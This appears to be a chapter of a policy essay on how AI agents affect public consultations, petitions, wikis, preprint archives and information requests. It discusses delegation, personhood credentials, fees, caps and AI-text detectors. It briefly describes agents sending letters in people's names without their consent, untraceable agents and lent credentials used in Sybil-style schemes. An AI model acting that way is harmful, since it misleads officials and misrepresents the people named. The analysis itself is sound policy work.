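AI can also make reviewers do more work. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar et al., 2025) describes an experiment at ICLR 2025 in which an AI system commented on over 20,000 randomly selected reviews about an hour after reviewers submitted them. The system was meant to reduce the number of uninformative reviews, and reviewers could ignore its comments.

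Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews. According to Kim and colleagues, the revised reviews were longer, and evaluators who did not know which version they were reading found them more informative. The evaluators' judgment is better evidence than length alone, since AI can easily add words, but it does not establish that the reviewers were more often right about the papers. The system also needed a person to write a review first, so it did not replace reading the papers.

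AAAI, another large AI conference, went further in its 2026 review process with a pilot that gave each paper an official AI review alongside at least two human ones (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, participants rated the AI reviews well on technical points but saw them as a complement to human reviews. In one survey, 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews, while 54% of respondents at ICML 2026 supported trying them in some form.

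Human reviewing is not a very high standard. In an earlier experiment mentioned by Kim and colleagues, researchers inserted a flaw into a paper at a machine-learning conference, and only one of 79 human reviews identified it. GPT-4, a model from 2023, could find certain flaws. NeurIPS is comparing unassisted reviewing with two kinds of AI help at its 2026 conference, one open-ended and one with more structured guidance. For each paper, it randomly assigns reviewers to one of these three conditions. If the organisers also included papers with known errors, they could measure whether AI help makes reviewers better at finding them.

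## Who counts as the participant

Scientific conferences can let authors use AI because a named person still answers for each paper. Petitions and public consultations rarely specify how much of a submission must come from the person whose name is on it. When people wrote their own letters, the signer had usually decided to send the letter and knew what it said. An AI agent can send a letter in the name of someone who did not decide to send it or does not know what it says.

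### Six letters against one rule

Suppose a local authority receives six kinds of letter opposing the same rule:

1. A resident who cannot type because of a disability dictates her objections to an AI system, listens to the letter it produces and sends it.
2. A resident asks an AI system for a letter opposing the rule and approves it unread.
3. A resident once told an agent to object to anything that would harm him. The agent finds the rule and objects.
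4. A campaign firm uses AI to write a different letter for each of 5,000 residents, who all agree to send one.
5. The firm does the same without asking the residents.
6. An agent sends a letter, and nobody can find out who operates it.

An ordinary signed letter would get a "yes" in every column of this table.

| Letter | Did a real person take part? | Did they agree to this letter? | Do they know what it says? | Can officials find someone to answer for it? |
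|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approved unread | Yes | Yes | Roughly | Yes |
| Standing instruction | Yes | Only in general, beforehand | Perhaps not | Yes, if the agent names him |
| Firm, with consent | Yes | Yes | If the firm showed it to them | Yes |
| Firm, without consent | Not the person named | No | No | Only if they trace the firm |
| Untraceable agent | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |

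The dictated letter differs from a handwritten one only in the equipment used to write it. A rule based on who produced the sentences would exclude this resident for no good reason. The unread letter is harder to defend, but people have long signed petitions after reading only the title. An authority that rejected the letter would have to reject those signatures too, and it could not tell which signers had read the text.

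The firm's letters could be identical with or without the residents' consent, so it matters what the residents agreed to. If everyone sends the same template, a resident can read it once and approve it. But if AI writes 5,000 versions, each resident has to see their own, because it might include a false detail, such as a child with asthma. Consent can also go out of date. The South Coast air district amended its rules halfway through the CiviClick campaign, and a resident who opposed the first version might have accepted the second.

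Where to draw the line depends on how the institution uses the letters. Officials who count them as evidence of support need each one to represent a person who agreed to it, which rules out the last two kinds. Officials looking for facts might find one in any of the six, including the letter from the untraceable agent. On a wiki, other editors most need somebody who will answer questions and fix mistakes. The standing instruction is hard to place because the resident is real and would probably approve of the letter, but he has only agreed to a policy.

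### The argument for delegation

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that people should usually be free to act through agents. They are mainly concerned with commercial platforms that block agents, but they state the principle generally. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A user is entitled to use some service.
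2. When people exercise an entitlement through an authorised delegate, the delegate relies on their entitlement and needs none of its own.
3. An AI agent is such a delegate if it stays within its user's instructions and within the limits that bind the user.
4. Blocking the agent therefore blocks the user.
5. So there should be a strong presumption against blocking it.

For the second premise, they point to relatives who make medical decisions for a patient, and to the long-established law on agents and principals, which also determines when a delegate has exceeded their authority. Public offices already deal with delegates of a kind. Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026), in *RADAR*, note that many people, especially in poorer countries, reach online government services through a cybercafé employee or an accountant.

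An obvious objection to the third premise is that platforms may forbid users to share an account with a friend. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend might otherwise have paid for access, whereas an agent gains nothing for itself and would never have been a customer. They think an agent is more like a browser, which users may choose.

Two further principles limit this freedom. Under the transparency principle, platforms disclose which agents they block and why, and agents identify themselves and the people they act for. If the user could have acted anonymously, the agent only has to show that somebody authorised it. Under the principle of proportional restriction, a platform may restrict agents only to deal with a concrete risk. The restriction must help, must be the mildest measure that would work, and must not do more harm than good. Evidence of risk can come from past incidents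 or safety tests, but speculation is not enough.

The demand for transparency has some merit for public services. Jordan and colleagues tested how well chatbots could describe government services in 166 countries and how well agents could reach them. The chatbots scored higher than the agents in every country. A person whose agent cannot reach a service learns only that the task failed, not whether the site blocked the agent. Jordan and colleagues accept that some barriers exist for good security reasons. They collected their data in March 2026, so today's agents may get further.

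### Wikipedia as a test of the argument

Pattison and colleagues discuss TomWikiAssist as an objection to their view. They write that one such agent may not be a serious problem, but hundreds could overwhelm the volunteers who review pages. They answer that Wikipedia's reaction is "fully compatible with our principles", because a platform may restrict agents where there is demonstrated harm.

This answer is too quick. TomWikiAssist itself did little damage to articles, so the case for excluding it rests largely on the harm that hundreds of agents might do if they followed it. The principle allows for anticipated harm if somebody can show how it would happen, and Wikipedia's editors can, since fluent text takes a long time to check. It is harder to show that a milder measure wouldn't be enough. English Wikipedia's ban also covers text from an editor who used a model and then checked every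 source. A limit of five edits a day, or a requirement to name the operator, would be milder. Editors could reply that enforcing either would take attention they are short of.

Some editors support the ban for a different reason. They want people to write the encyclopedia. Pattison and colleagues would have to treat that as a request to preserve a space for humans. They allow such spaces, giving support groups as an example, but only as exceptions that need a concrete justification.

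The first premise is also in doubt for Wikipedia, because its volunteers decide what a contributor is entitled to do. If they permit people to add only text that people wrote, a user is not entitled to add a model's text and so has no such entitlement to delegate. A platform could abuse this reply by defining every service as "for humans only", but the reply is more convincing for a volunteer project that writes its rules in public than for a shop that wants customers to see its advertisements.

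### Delegating a say

The second premise is plausible for buying a train ticket, since the passenger wants the ticket and doesn't care who fills in the form. It is less plausible when an entitlement is valuable because its holder uses it in person. A juror can't send a substitute, even one with better judgement. Voting falls in between. A voter in a UK parliamentary election can appoint a proxy, but the law prevents anyone from collecting votes in bulk. Since 2023, one person may act as proxy for at most four voters, no more than two of whom may live in the UK.

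If the resident with the standing instruction has an old gas heater and a daughter with asthma, rules like those in South Coast would both harm and help him. An agent told to object to anything harmful might object because of the fee on gas heaters. An official who counted the letter would take it as the resident's considered view, though he had never weighed the fee against the benefit to his daughter.

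If many residents gave similar instructions to agents running on the same model, the model would in effect do this weighing for all of them. An update that made it slightly more sensitive to costs could produce thousands of extra objections, even if no resident had changed their mind. The limit of four prevents a human proxy from gaining the same kind of power by holding thousands of votes.

The number of submissions is a separate problem. Someone who spends two hours a week on objections, at 20 minutes each, can send about 300 a year. An agent could send 10,000, and its user would be entitled to send each one. Pattison and colleagues partly anticipate this. They defend agents that do what their users would be "able and entitled" to do, and distinguish them from agents used in superhuman ways. If being "able" includes having the time, the agent should stop at about 300, which would save its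 user time without increasing his influence.

An objection to bulk delegation should not rule out forms of it that people already accept. Members of a motoring association let its staff answer consultations for them for years, and hardly anyone minds. But the association sends one letter and states how many members it has, so officials know what they have received. Standing instructions could work the same way if an agent service sent one submission and stated how many users it represented. Alternatively, the agent could draft each letter and wait for its user to approve it. This would take the user a few seconds and turn the third case into the second. For procedures that count people, requiring this approval seems best.

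There should still be exceptions. The comparison with medical decisions is most persuasive for people who cannot act for themselves. A resident too ill to follow local politics for six months may be able to take part only through a standing instruction.

### Better agents for people with more money

Even if everyone had the same right to delegate to an AI agent, some people would have better agents than others. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of advantage: whether people have an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. In a consultation on a new housing estate, a resident's free agent might write one reasonable letter. The developer's agents could read all the technical reports, find the weak point in each objection and prepare a reply.

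Sharp and colleagues cite research in which the returns from adding agents fell steeply when the agents were much alike, because their outputs overlapped. A hundred copies of one agent may therefore find few facts that the first ten missed, but they would still add to a count of letters. Limits on submissions per person could reduce the advantage in numbers, but the difference in quality would remain.

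Agents could also narrow existing gaps by giving everyone the kind of help that rich people already pay for. Sharp and colleagues describe both possibilities and do not predict which will happen. They warn that if public services adapt to agents, people without one could be worse off than before, and that people with few alternatives would suffer most from a bad agent or an interrupted service.

Pattison and colleagues concede that the weaker agent tended to lose in early studies of agents negotiating with each other. They leave open whether this is worse than existing inequality. The studies apply only partly to consultations, which are not negotiations between two agents. The danger is greater when one side's gain is the other's loss, as with the housing estate, than when each person claims a benefit for themselves.

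### California's bot law

The delegation argument requires agents to identify themselves, which operators have to be willing to arrange. California has had a disclosure law since July 2019. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, it is illegal to use a bot to communicate online with a person in California under these conditions:

- The user of the bot intends to mislead the person about its artificial identity.
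- The purpose is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the message.
- The aim is to encourage a sale or purchase, or to influence a vote in an election.

According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model*, the law applies only to platforms with at least 10 million monthly visitors in the United States. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

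The law would hardly affect wikis, court claims or public comments. For example, a vote by a regulator's board is not an election, so the law probably would not have covered the emails to the South Coast board even if an undisclosed bot had sent them all.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) describes a bill that would have gone much further, covering any bot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human, whatever its purpose. The bot would have had to disclose what it was at first contact and answer truthfully when asked. Amendments were meant to exempt bots under some form of human oversight, but it is unclear whether a resident who approves a bot's letters without reading them would count as overseeing it. The bill stalled in a Senate committee that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

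### Why disclosure mostly binds the honest

The Assembly committee acknowledged that "bad actors likely would not disclose". Suppose 100 operators run agents on a wiki that removes the work of any agent that identifies itself. If 60 of them disclose, the wiki removes their agents' work, while the other 40 agents keep editing until somebody notices them. The rule has then removed the operators who were willing to obey it and left only those willing to deceive.

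In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) borrow an argument from economics. If agents have a way to prove that a trustworthy person stands behind them, those that can will do so, and people will distrust the ones that stay silent. This could work in a marketplace where everyone knows which accounts are agents, but it fails where an agent can pass for a person, because most silent accounts there belong to people with nothing to disclose.

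A duty to disclose still has some use. Like Wikipedia's ban on AI text, it lets editors act against a hidden agent without first finding errors. Honest operators also learn what the community expects, and some people who might otherwise set up an agent without much thought may decide against it.

Such rules can also harm people. The Knight Institute points out that a careless definition of "bot" could cover voice-to-text software, so the resident who dictates her letter might have to label it as a machine's. Platforms that detect bots by measuring keystrokes and mouse movements could also mistake her for one. An early version of the California law would have given platforms 72 hours to label or remove an account that users had reported as a bot. The Knight Institute expected platforms to remove accounts instead of investigating them, which would have let people silence opponents with false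 reports.

Someone who contests a bot label may have to prove who they are. Lamo and Calo (2019) warn that enforcing disclosure laws could unmask anonymous speakers in this way. Calo said in an interview republished in Stanford CIS's *Is that tweet from a human?* that such a law "creates a tool to unmask people just by calling them bots".

### An agent without an operator

Disclosure does not solve the problem of the sixth letter, whose agent may say it is an AI while its operator stays hidden. Leibo and Vezhnevets (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, suggest that societies could give some agents their own obligations, so that there is an "individual" to sanction, without first deciding whether an AI is conscious. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes a central worry among critics, that nobody can jail an AI and that it may own only what its creators gave it.

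The critics have the stronger argument for petitions and wikis. The usual sanction there is to block an account, which has little effect on an agent whose operator can open another for free. A sanction works only if the agent stands to lose something scarce, such as a deposit or the backing of an identifiable person. Without that, an institution can undo what the agent did but can do little to deter the next attempt.

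### How a personhood credential works

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many participants to gain more than one share of influence. A personhood credential is supposed to prevent this by letting people prove that they are distinct human beings without revealing who they are. Adler and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI and Microsoft, proposed the term for systems in which an issuer gives each person at most one credential and nobody can trace what the person does with it, even if the issuer and the websites compare records. The underlying cryptography dates back to the 1980s.

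In one common design, a person would sign a petition as follows:

1. The person enrols with an issuer, such as a government office, using evidence that involved a check in the physical world. A passport would do. The issuer makes sure that it has not already given this person a credential.
2. The person's phone stores the credential together with a secret number.
3. When the person signs, the phone computes a code from the secret number and the name of the petition. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the code comes from a valid credential without showing which one.
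4. The petition site accepts the signature if it has not seen the code before.

If the same person signs again, the phone produces the same code and the site rejects it. A different petition gets a different code, so nobody can link the two signatures by comparing codes. The design assumes that AI cannot pass the check in the physical world or break the cryptography.

Adler and colleagues prefer several competing issuers, because a single one would have a lot of power over who can take part. But each person can then hold several credentials. If a petition site accepted five issuers, an operator could reach 100,000 signatures with 20,000 people, though that is still far harder than inventing 100,000 email addresses.

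The best-known deployment is World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. World scans people's irises and has offered them cryptocurrency for taking part. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (October 2026) reported that people there could download the app but still had to visit one of World's scanning devices to prove they were human. Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026) reported that the company was also offering its checks to banks.

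The payments raise a question of consent. In January 2025 Brazil's data-protection authority barred the company from paying for iris scans, reasoning that payment could compromise the free choice of people who need money. A credential meant to protect public participation would have a poor basis if some people enrolled mainly because they needed cash. Those people might also be the most willing to lend out their credentials.

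### Lending a credential to an agent

A credential shows that a real person enrolled, but not who is using it now. Somebody can sign up in person, unlock the credential and let an agent do everything else. Adler and colleagues give the example of a user who hands a single verified dating profile to an agent that runs a romance scam. The credential limits the scammer to one profile instead of hundreds, but it doesn't stop the scam.

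They also foresee "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts and pass them on to bots. Periodic checks that the original holder still has the credential would make this harder, as would limits on how often a person can use it with each service. If people would lend a credential for one petition for €5, an invented price, an operator could buy 100,000 signatures for €500,000. The attack would now require a large budget and thousands of accomplices, any of whom might talk to a journalist.

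In March 2026 World released AgentKit, a product that lets verified people delegate their identity to AI agents. Snow (2026) remarked in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* that the company was now helping bots "borrow a person's humanity". World calls an agent with this delegated identity a "human-backed agent", according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans* reported after a later expansion that users can connect general-purpose agents such as Claude Code and OpenClaw.

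The operator of a website that accepts such an agent learns that one distinct person is behind it. If that person runs 50 agents, the operator can in principle count them as one participant, and can suspend the person when an agent misbehaves. Adler and colleagues regard this as a main benefit, because it makes the person accountable without naming them. But the operator does not learn whether the person has read the petition or even knows it exists. The operator could not tell from the credential whether a resident dictated her letter or gave her agent a standing instruction.

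The protection also disappears if a system treats agents as participants in their own right. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), stopping one operator from running many seemingly independent agents is an unsolved problem, since an agent has no body to scan and copying one costs almost nothing. The paper suggests distinguishing agents by the model they run on, by statements from their operators or by a deposit, and finds that no current standard ensures each agent is a distinct participant.

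### Electronic identity, vouching and anonymity

Institutions can check participants in other ways, or decide not to check them. The table compares four approaches.

| Approach | What it establishes | What still gets through | Whom it may shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic identity | Which eligible citizen signed | A citizen who lets an agent use their login | People without one, and people who fear an official record |
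| Personhood credential | That the holder is a distinct person | A lent credential | People who cannot enrol |
| Vouching | That an existing member trusts the newcomer | An impostor who behaves well for long enough | Newcomers who know nobody |
| Anonymous commenting | Nothing about the sender | Any agent or invented person | Nobody |

European citizens' initiatives use the first approach. An initiative asks the European Commission to propose a law and needs a million signatures, including a minimum number in each of at least seven EU countries. Citizens can sign with a national electronic identity or type in their details, which include an identity document number in some countries and an address and date of birth in others. National authorities then verify the signatures, and may do so by checking a sample.

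An operator would find it harder to invent signers here than on the British Parliament's site, which asks for much less. Stolen details would be more useful than invented ones. Because signers can type in their details instead of using an electronic identity, the system is only as secure as the typed form and the checks that follow. Making electronic identity compulsory would remove that weakness but exclude citizens without one. It would also reduce privacy somewhat. Adler and colleagues note that Estonia's national ID card does not conceal which holder is acting.

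Vouching suits small groups whose members work together for years. Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, expects existing members to vouch for the work and identity of people who want to join as developers. In early 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool that lets any software project require a trusted person to vouch for newcomers before they contribute. Someone who vouches has something to lose, and can consider things a credential doesn't cover, such as whether a newcomer understands the code they send.

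Vouching can fail against a patient attacker. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent about two years contributing to XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, and became one of its maintainers. Other accounts, probably fake, had pressed the original maintainer to accept more help. In 2024 a programmer discovered that Jia Tan's releases contained a hidden way into other people's computers. Adler and colleagues worry that AI agents could pursue many such schemes at once, since they do not get tired of waiting. Vouching is also useless for a petition, because nobody could know 100,000 signers well enough.

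US notice-and-comment rulemaking allows anonymous submissions, and there are good reasons to keep them. A worker who knows that a factory's safety guards don't work may tell the regulator only if the employer can't find out who wrote the comment. The agency can investigate the claim without knowing the worker's name. If it required proof of identity, it would lose such comments and gain little, since it is not supposed to decide by counting comments. Anonymity is harder to justify for petitions, because an anonymous signature contains no fact that officials could check.

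### People without accepted identification

Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people worldwide (roughly one in ten) have no official identification document, and that 3.3 billion (roughly four in ten) have no official digital identity they can use for online transactions. Refugees may find it especially hard to obtain or keep a credential. The shares are probably much lower among people who sign petitions in rich countries, but they could still matter.

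Staff removed false signatures from the 2016 petition for a second Brexit referendum, and these came to about 2% of the total. If every signer had needed a credential and slightly more than 2% of the genuine signers had lacked one, the requirement would have excluded more real people than the number of false signatures staff removed. Staff may have missed other false signatures, which would strengthen the case for credentials. But some people who had a credential would have found it too troublesome to use, which would weaken the case.

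Other people could get a credential but have reason to fear it. The Knight Institute lists journalists, transgender people and survivors of domestic violence among those who rely on anonymity or pseudonyms for their safety. A well-designed credential would not reveal their names, but Adler and colleagues accept that people may not believe this, and that websites can still track visitors through their browsers. A hostile government could also refuse credentials to dissidents or prevent them from reaching an issuer.

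Adler and colleagues think credentials would exclude fewer people if they were optional. A petition site could accept every signature and publish two totals, one for all signers and one for those with a credential. Officials would then see how much of the support they could verify, and nobody would lose the right to sign. But Adler and colleagues also recognise that officials might come to discount everyone in the unverified group, including people with the best reasons to stay anonymous.

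## Fees, caps and detectors

An office whose submissions have doubled needs relief within weeks, but identity systems take years to build. Schmitz and colleagues say the office can either suppress demand by making submissions harder or less rewarding, or raise its capacity with more staff, better forms or its own AI tools.

Suppression is faster than hiring staff or redesigning a service because it needs little preparation. An office that already takes online payments can introduce a fee almost at once. Japanese authorities used internet addresses to block submissions to a consultation on energy policy. Hiring needs a budget, and redesign often needs new legislation and the cooperation of several agencies. In the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments had introduced AI tools in 21, added obstacles to suppress demand in 14 and made small changes to the service in 13. Schmitz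 and colleagues think suppression could still become the default, because little else is available once a surge is under way.

They expect suppression to work in most cases but to reduce access. Obstacles most deter poor people and people with weak computer skills, who are often the people an AI agent could have helped. An office can sometimes avoid this by targeting whoever profits from the surge. A Dutch reform stopped firms from collecting fees on certain objections to property valuations. Homeowners could still object themselves, though those who had relied on the firms lost some help.

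### Why a flat fee misses the campaign

Suppose an office charges €50 for each request. A tenant with €60 left for the week would have to spend most of it to send one. A company with a €5 million contract at stake could send 100 requests for €5,000, a thousandth of the contract's value. The fee is much less likely to deter the company than the tenant.

Fees work better against people who care little about each request. In 2023–24, requests for documents held by eSafety, Australia's online-safety regulator, rose by 2,288%, according to a Senate committee report. Many came through a website, as part of a campaign to divert the regulator's staff from their other work. Probably few supporters would have paid $50 each to join in, though a rich organiser could have paid for them.

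A fee also does little to discourage long submissions, since a 4,000-page letter costs no more to file than a single page. It does not stop people who expect to win more than they pay. The number of self-represented federal civil cases in the US nearly doubled despite a $405 filing fee, although courts can waive the fee for people who cannot afford it. Schmitz and colleagues note that many jurisdictions prohibit fees for welfare applications.

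### Australia's fee for information requests

Australia's freedom-of-information law lets people ask the federal government for documents it holds. The government abolished application fees in 2010 and proposed in September 2025 to bring them back, partly because of AI. The bill left the amount to later regulations, but participants in the Senate inquiry expected a fee of about A$50. Most Australian states and territories already charge between A$30 and A$57.65.

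The bill would have exempted people asking for their own personal information, who make up 74% of applicants, from the fee, and it required the regulations to provide waivers for financial hardship. Critics replied that a $50 fee would not deter a foreign government or a large company, while a small news outlet might need to make hundreds of requests a year. Even 100 requests would cost the outlet $5,000.

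The fee could not have paid for much of the work of handling requests. Officials received 43,456 requests in 2024–25, so charging $50 for the 26% that did not concern personal information would have raised at most about $565,000. The year before, they had spent more than a million hours on requests, about 29 hours each. The fee would therefore have had to save money mainly by discouraging requests.

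There was little evidence that AI was causing the work. The Attorney-General's Department told the committee that some agencies were receiving AI-assisted requests, which were often long and so unclear that officials had to ask several times what the applicant wanted. But *No bots about it* (Johnson, 2025) reported that officials admitted they could not identify requests from AI bots. According to *Government backs down on FOI law reforms*, in the legal magazine LSJ, the department also acknowledged that the system was not being overwhelmed at the time, but said it might be in future.

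The government withdrew the bill on 5 March 2026 because it lacked the votes in the Senate. InDaily Queensland's *Labor scraps controversial freedom of information bill* (2026) lists the opposition, the Greens, independents and transparency groups among its opponents. The Parliament of Australia's *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* (2025) gives its status as "Not Proceeding". Schmitz and colleagues at one point list the fee among responses that appear effective, but Australia never reintroduced it. Researchers could get better evidence by checking whether requests have grown faster since 2023 in the Australian Capital Territory, which charges no application fee, than in parts of Australia that charge one.

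### Waivers and refundable deposits

A waiver removes the fee for people who can prove hardship, but they have to fill in another form and provide more documents. The Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group, warned the Senate committee that people find such exemptions hard to navigate. An AI agent could help an honest applicant with the form, but it could also help someone falsely claim hardship. If an office required a document that only poor people have, such as a benefits card, it would exclude poor people who are too embarrassed to apply for benefits.

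A refundable deposit would distinguish better between honest and abusive senders. Suppose each sender pays €50 and gets it back unless officials judge the submission abusive. An honest person with a 98% chance of a refund would lose €1 on average. An operator who expects to lose nine deposits in ten would lose an average of €45 per submission, or €45,000 for a thousand.

The tenant with €60 would still have to do without most of it until the refund arrived. Officials would also have to look at each submission before deciding about its deposit, so deposits would save work only by discouraging submissions. Senders who lost a deposit would need a way to appeal, which would create more work, and an office that disliked a persistent critic could punish them by keeping their deposit. Deposits therefore look best where somebody has to examine each submission anyway and abuse is easy to define, as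 with papers that contain invented references.

### A cap needs to know who is sending

An institution can instead limit how many submissions each person makes. If the limit is two a month, an operator with 500 accounts can still send 1,000, so the cap's effectiveness depends on how well the institution checks identity.

An Australian agency can ask to have an abusive requester declared vexatious, which restricts their future requests, but it must first show that one person sent the earlier ones. Because applicants may remain anonymous, agencies have often been unable to show this. The failed bill would have required a full name, which an AI agent could have invented. Whistleblowers would have had to choose between giving a false name and exposing themselves. Welfare groups cited Robodebt, a scheme that wrongly told benefit recipients they owed money, as a case where officials might have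 needed anonymity.

The most prominent recent cap is at arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Since 1 October 2026, each submitter may send at most two new papers per calendar month and have at most three under consideration at once. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) called this a stopgap and reasoned that before AI, people faced a practical limit on how fast they could produce independent papers, and volunteer moderators had to restrain only the few who far exceeded it.

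The archive received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers also led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the archive's editorial advisory council, said that a small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time (quoted in Gault 2026). As a result, other authors' papers could wait days or weeks.

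Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, the first month with the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September. Submissions had been growing by just under 3% a month over the previous two years, and at that rate October would have brought about 41,500. The actual figure was about 600 higher, which could easily be a normal fluctuation, and one month of data cannot show how many papers would have arrived without the cap.

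The total is also a poor measure of whether the cap works. If the most prolific authors had sent 2,000 fewer papers in October and everyone else had sent about 3,800 more, the total would have risen by the same amount, but moderators would have received fewer bad papers from the prolific authors. Several months of figures on papers per submitter, rejections and waiting times would be a better measure.

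The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns. At two papers a month each, ten co-authors could submit 20. Inventing submitters is harder, because since January the archive has required new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. Before that, an academic email address was enough.

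Avasthi (2026) objects that volunteers' time now determines how much science enters the record, and that even rejected papers count towards the limit. A scientist who uses AI to get results in days could reach that limit quickly, but could also put three small results into one paper, since the archive limits papers and not findings. That would be an improvement for moderators, who have complained about authors who split one study into several papers.

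### A limit on the work in one request

A cap on the number of requests does not prevent anyone from sending one enormous request. The Australian bill also let officials refuse a request that would take them more than 40 hours, as some requests had taken more than 200. Existing law already let them refuse work that would "substantially and unreasonably" divert an agency's resources, but a fixed limit on hours is easier to apply.

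The rule would have applied to serious investigations as well as rambling AI-written requests. Emily Mitchell, an investigative researcher, told the committee that several of her inquiries would have exceeded the 40-hour limit, including one into hundreds of incidents in immigration detention. The Law Council of Australia added that a badly organised agency would reach 40 hours sooner and so could refuse more requests. Someone using an AI agent could also easily divide a 200-hour request into five of 40 hours, unless officials could treat them as one. An ordinary applicant might give up after the first refusal.

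### Appointments and time limits

Requiring people to appear in person would stop an agent from submitting anything on its own and make using a false name riskier. But a person can still bring a statement that AI wrote, and an organiser can pay to bus people in. About 250 people joined the South Coast air board's meeting on gas appliances in person or online, compared with more than 20,000 emails. Attendance was probably harder to fake than emails, but it depended mostly on who could spare the time.

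Appointments exclude people who cannot easily travel or get away, such as disabled people, carers, shift workers and those who live far from an office. A cleaner who would lose €90 in wages by attending will not pursue an appeal worth €80, whereas a company can send an employee during working hours. Some people could take part by post or through a representative, as British voters can when they sign a petition to recall their MP, but those options let software-written submissions back in.

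Time limits are worse because they can favour the agent. If a form closes after 20 minutes, an agent will finish it in seconds, while someone who reads slowly, uses a screen reader or has to look for a document may not finish at all. An office could instead make everyone wait ten minutes before submitting, but while the wait delays a person, an agent can open 1,000 forms and wait for them all at once.

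### When most comments are human

Officials could leave everyone free to submit and use software to find AI-written text. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 comments, and AI wrote 100 of them. A detector catches 95% of the AI-written comments and wrongly flags 2% of those that people wrote:

- It correctly flags 95 of the 100 AI-written comments.
- It wrongly flags 18 of the 900 human-written ones.
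- Of the 113 flagged comments, 18, or about one in six, are from people who wrote their own.

The error rate is small, but it applies to human-written comments, which outnumber AI-written ones nine to one. The table shows what share of flagged comments would be human-written at other error rates, if the detector still catches 95% of AI text.

| Human-written comments wrongly flagged | If AI wrote 10% of all comments | If AI wrote 1% of all comments |
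|---|---|---|
| 25% | 70% | 96% |
| 2% | 16% | 68% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 34% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

An agency therefore needs a very low error rate if AI wrote few of the comments, and it usually does not know how many of them AI wrote.

### Error rates in recent tests

On long English texts, the best detectors now come close to the figures in the bottom row of the table. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested Pangram and several general-purpose models on public collections of essays, news, reviews and other writing. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught about 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. Emi of Pangram co-wrote the paper, but the other models did about as well as Pangram.

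These results count against a February 2026 prediction in Schneier on Security that editors and technology would probably lose the ability to tell human writing from machine writing. Detection improved as models became more capable, and it is cheap. At the prices Desai and colleagues give, checking a docket of 44,821 comments of similar length would cost about $1,200 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $17,000 with Pangram.

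Smaller tests are consistent with such low rates but cannot establish them. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and its competitor GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts. A detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human-written texts would still make no mistakes on 200 of them about one time in 20.

Many public comments are a few sentences long, much shorter than the texts in the Desai study, which averaged 751 words. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) found that a single cut-off produced very different rates of false accusation for different kinds of short text, and recommends never basing a decision about a person on a short-text detector alone.

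Non-native writers have had particular reason to worry about being wrongly flagged. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which one of seven detectors flagged nearly 98% of English-test essays by Chinese students as AI-written. Turnitin, which sells a detector, later reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Non-native writers who send short comments could therefore still face a higher risk. The same paper cites anecdotal evidence that people and detectors also mistake autistic people's writing for AI.

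More recent results depend heavily on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT existed, and found false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. After a native speaker edited the manuscripts, the false-positive rate rose from 25% to 32% for Fast-DetectGPT, a widely used research tool, but fell from 17% to 8% for another tool, MAGE. Paying a human editor could therefore make an author more or less likely to be wrongly flagged, depending on which detector the journal used.

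Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native speakers, so they could not measure whether the detectors were harsher on non-native writers. A low false-positive rate is also not enough to make a detector good, since a detector that never flagged anything would have a rate of 0%. But an agency that chose a free tool without testing it on its own commenters' writing could do a lot of damage.

Texts that mix human and AI writing cause the most trouble. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), the detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After an AI lightly edited human-written abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero 38% to 49%. These flags are correct on a site that forbids any AI editing, but they are false accusations on one that allows people to correct their English with AI.

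A detector's error rate also depends on which labels are counted as AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on university applicants' essays written before ChatGPT. The detectors rarely labelled these essays as AI-written, but made many more mistakes when the label "mixed" also counted as AI use. An office that wants few false accusations should ignore the "mixed" label, though it will then miss many people who used AI for part of the text.

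### Whose view it is

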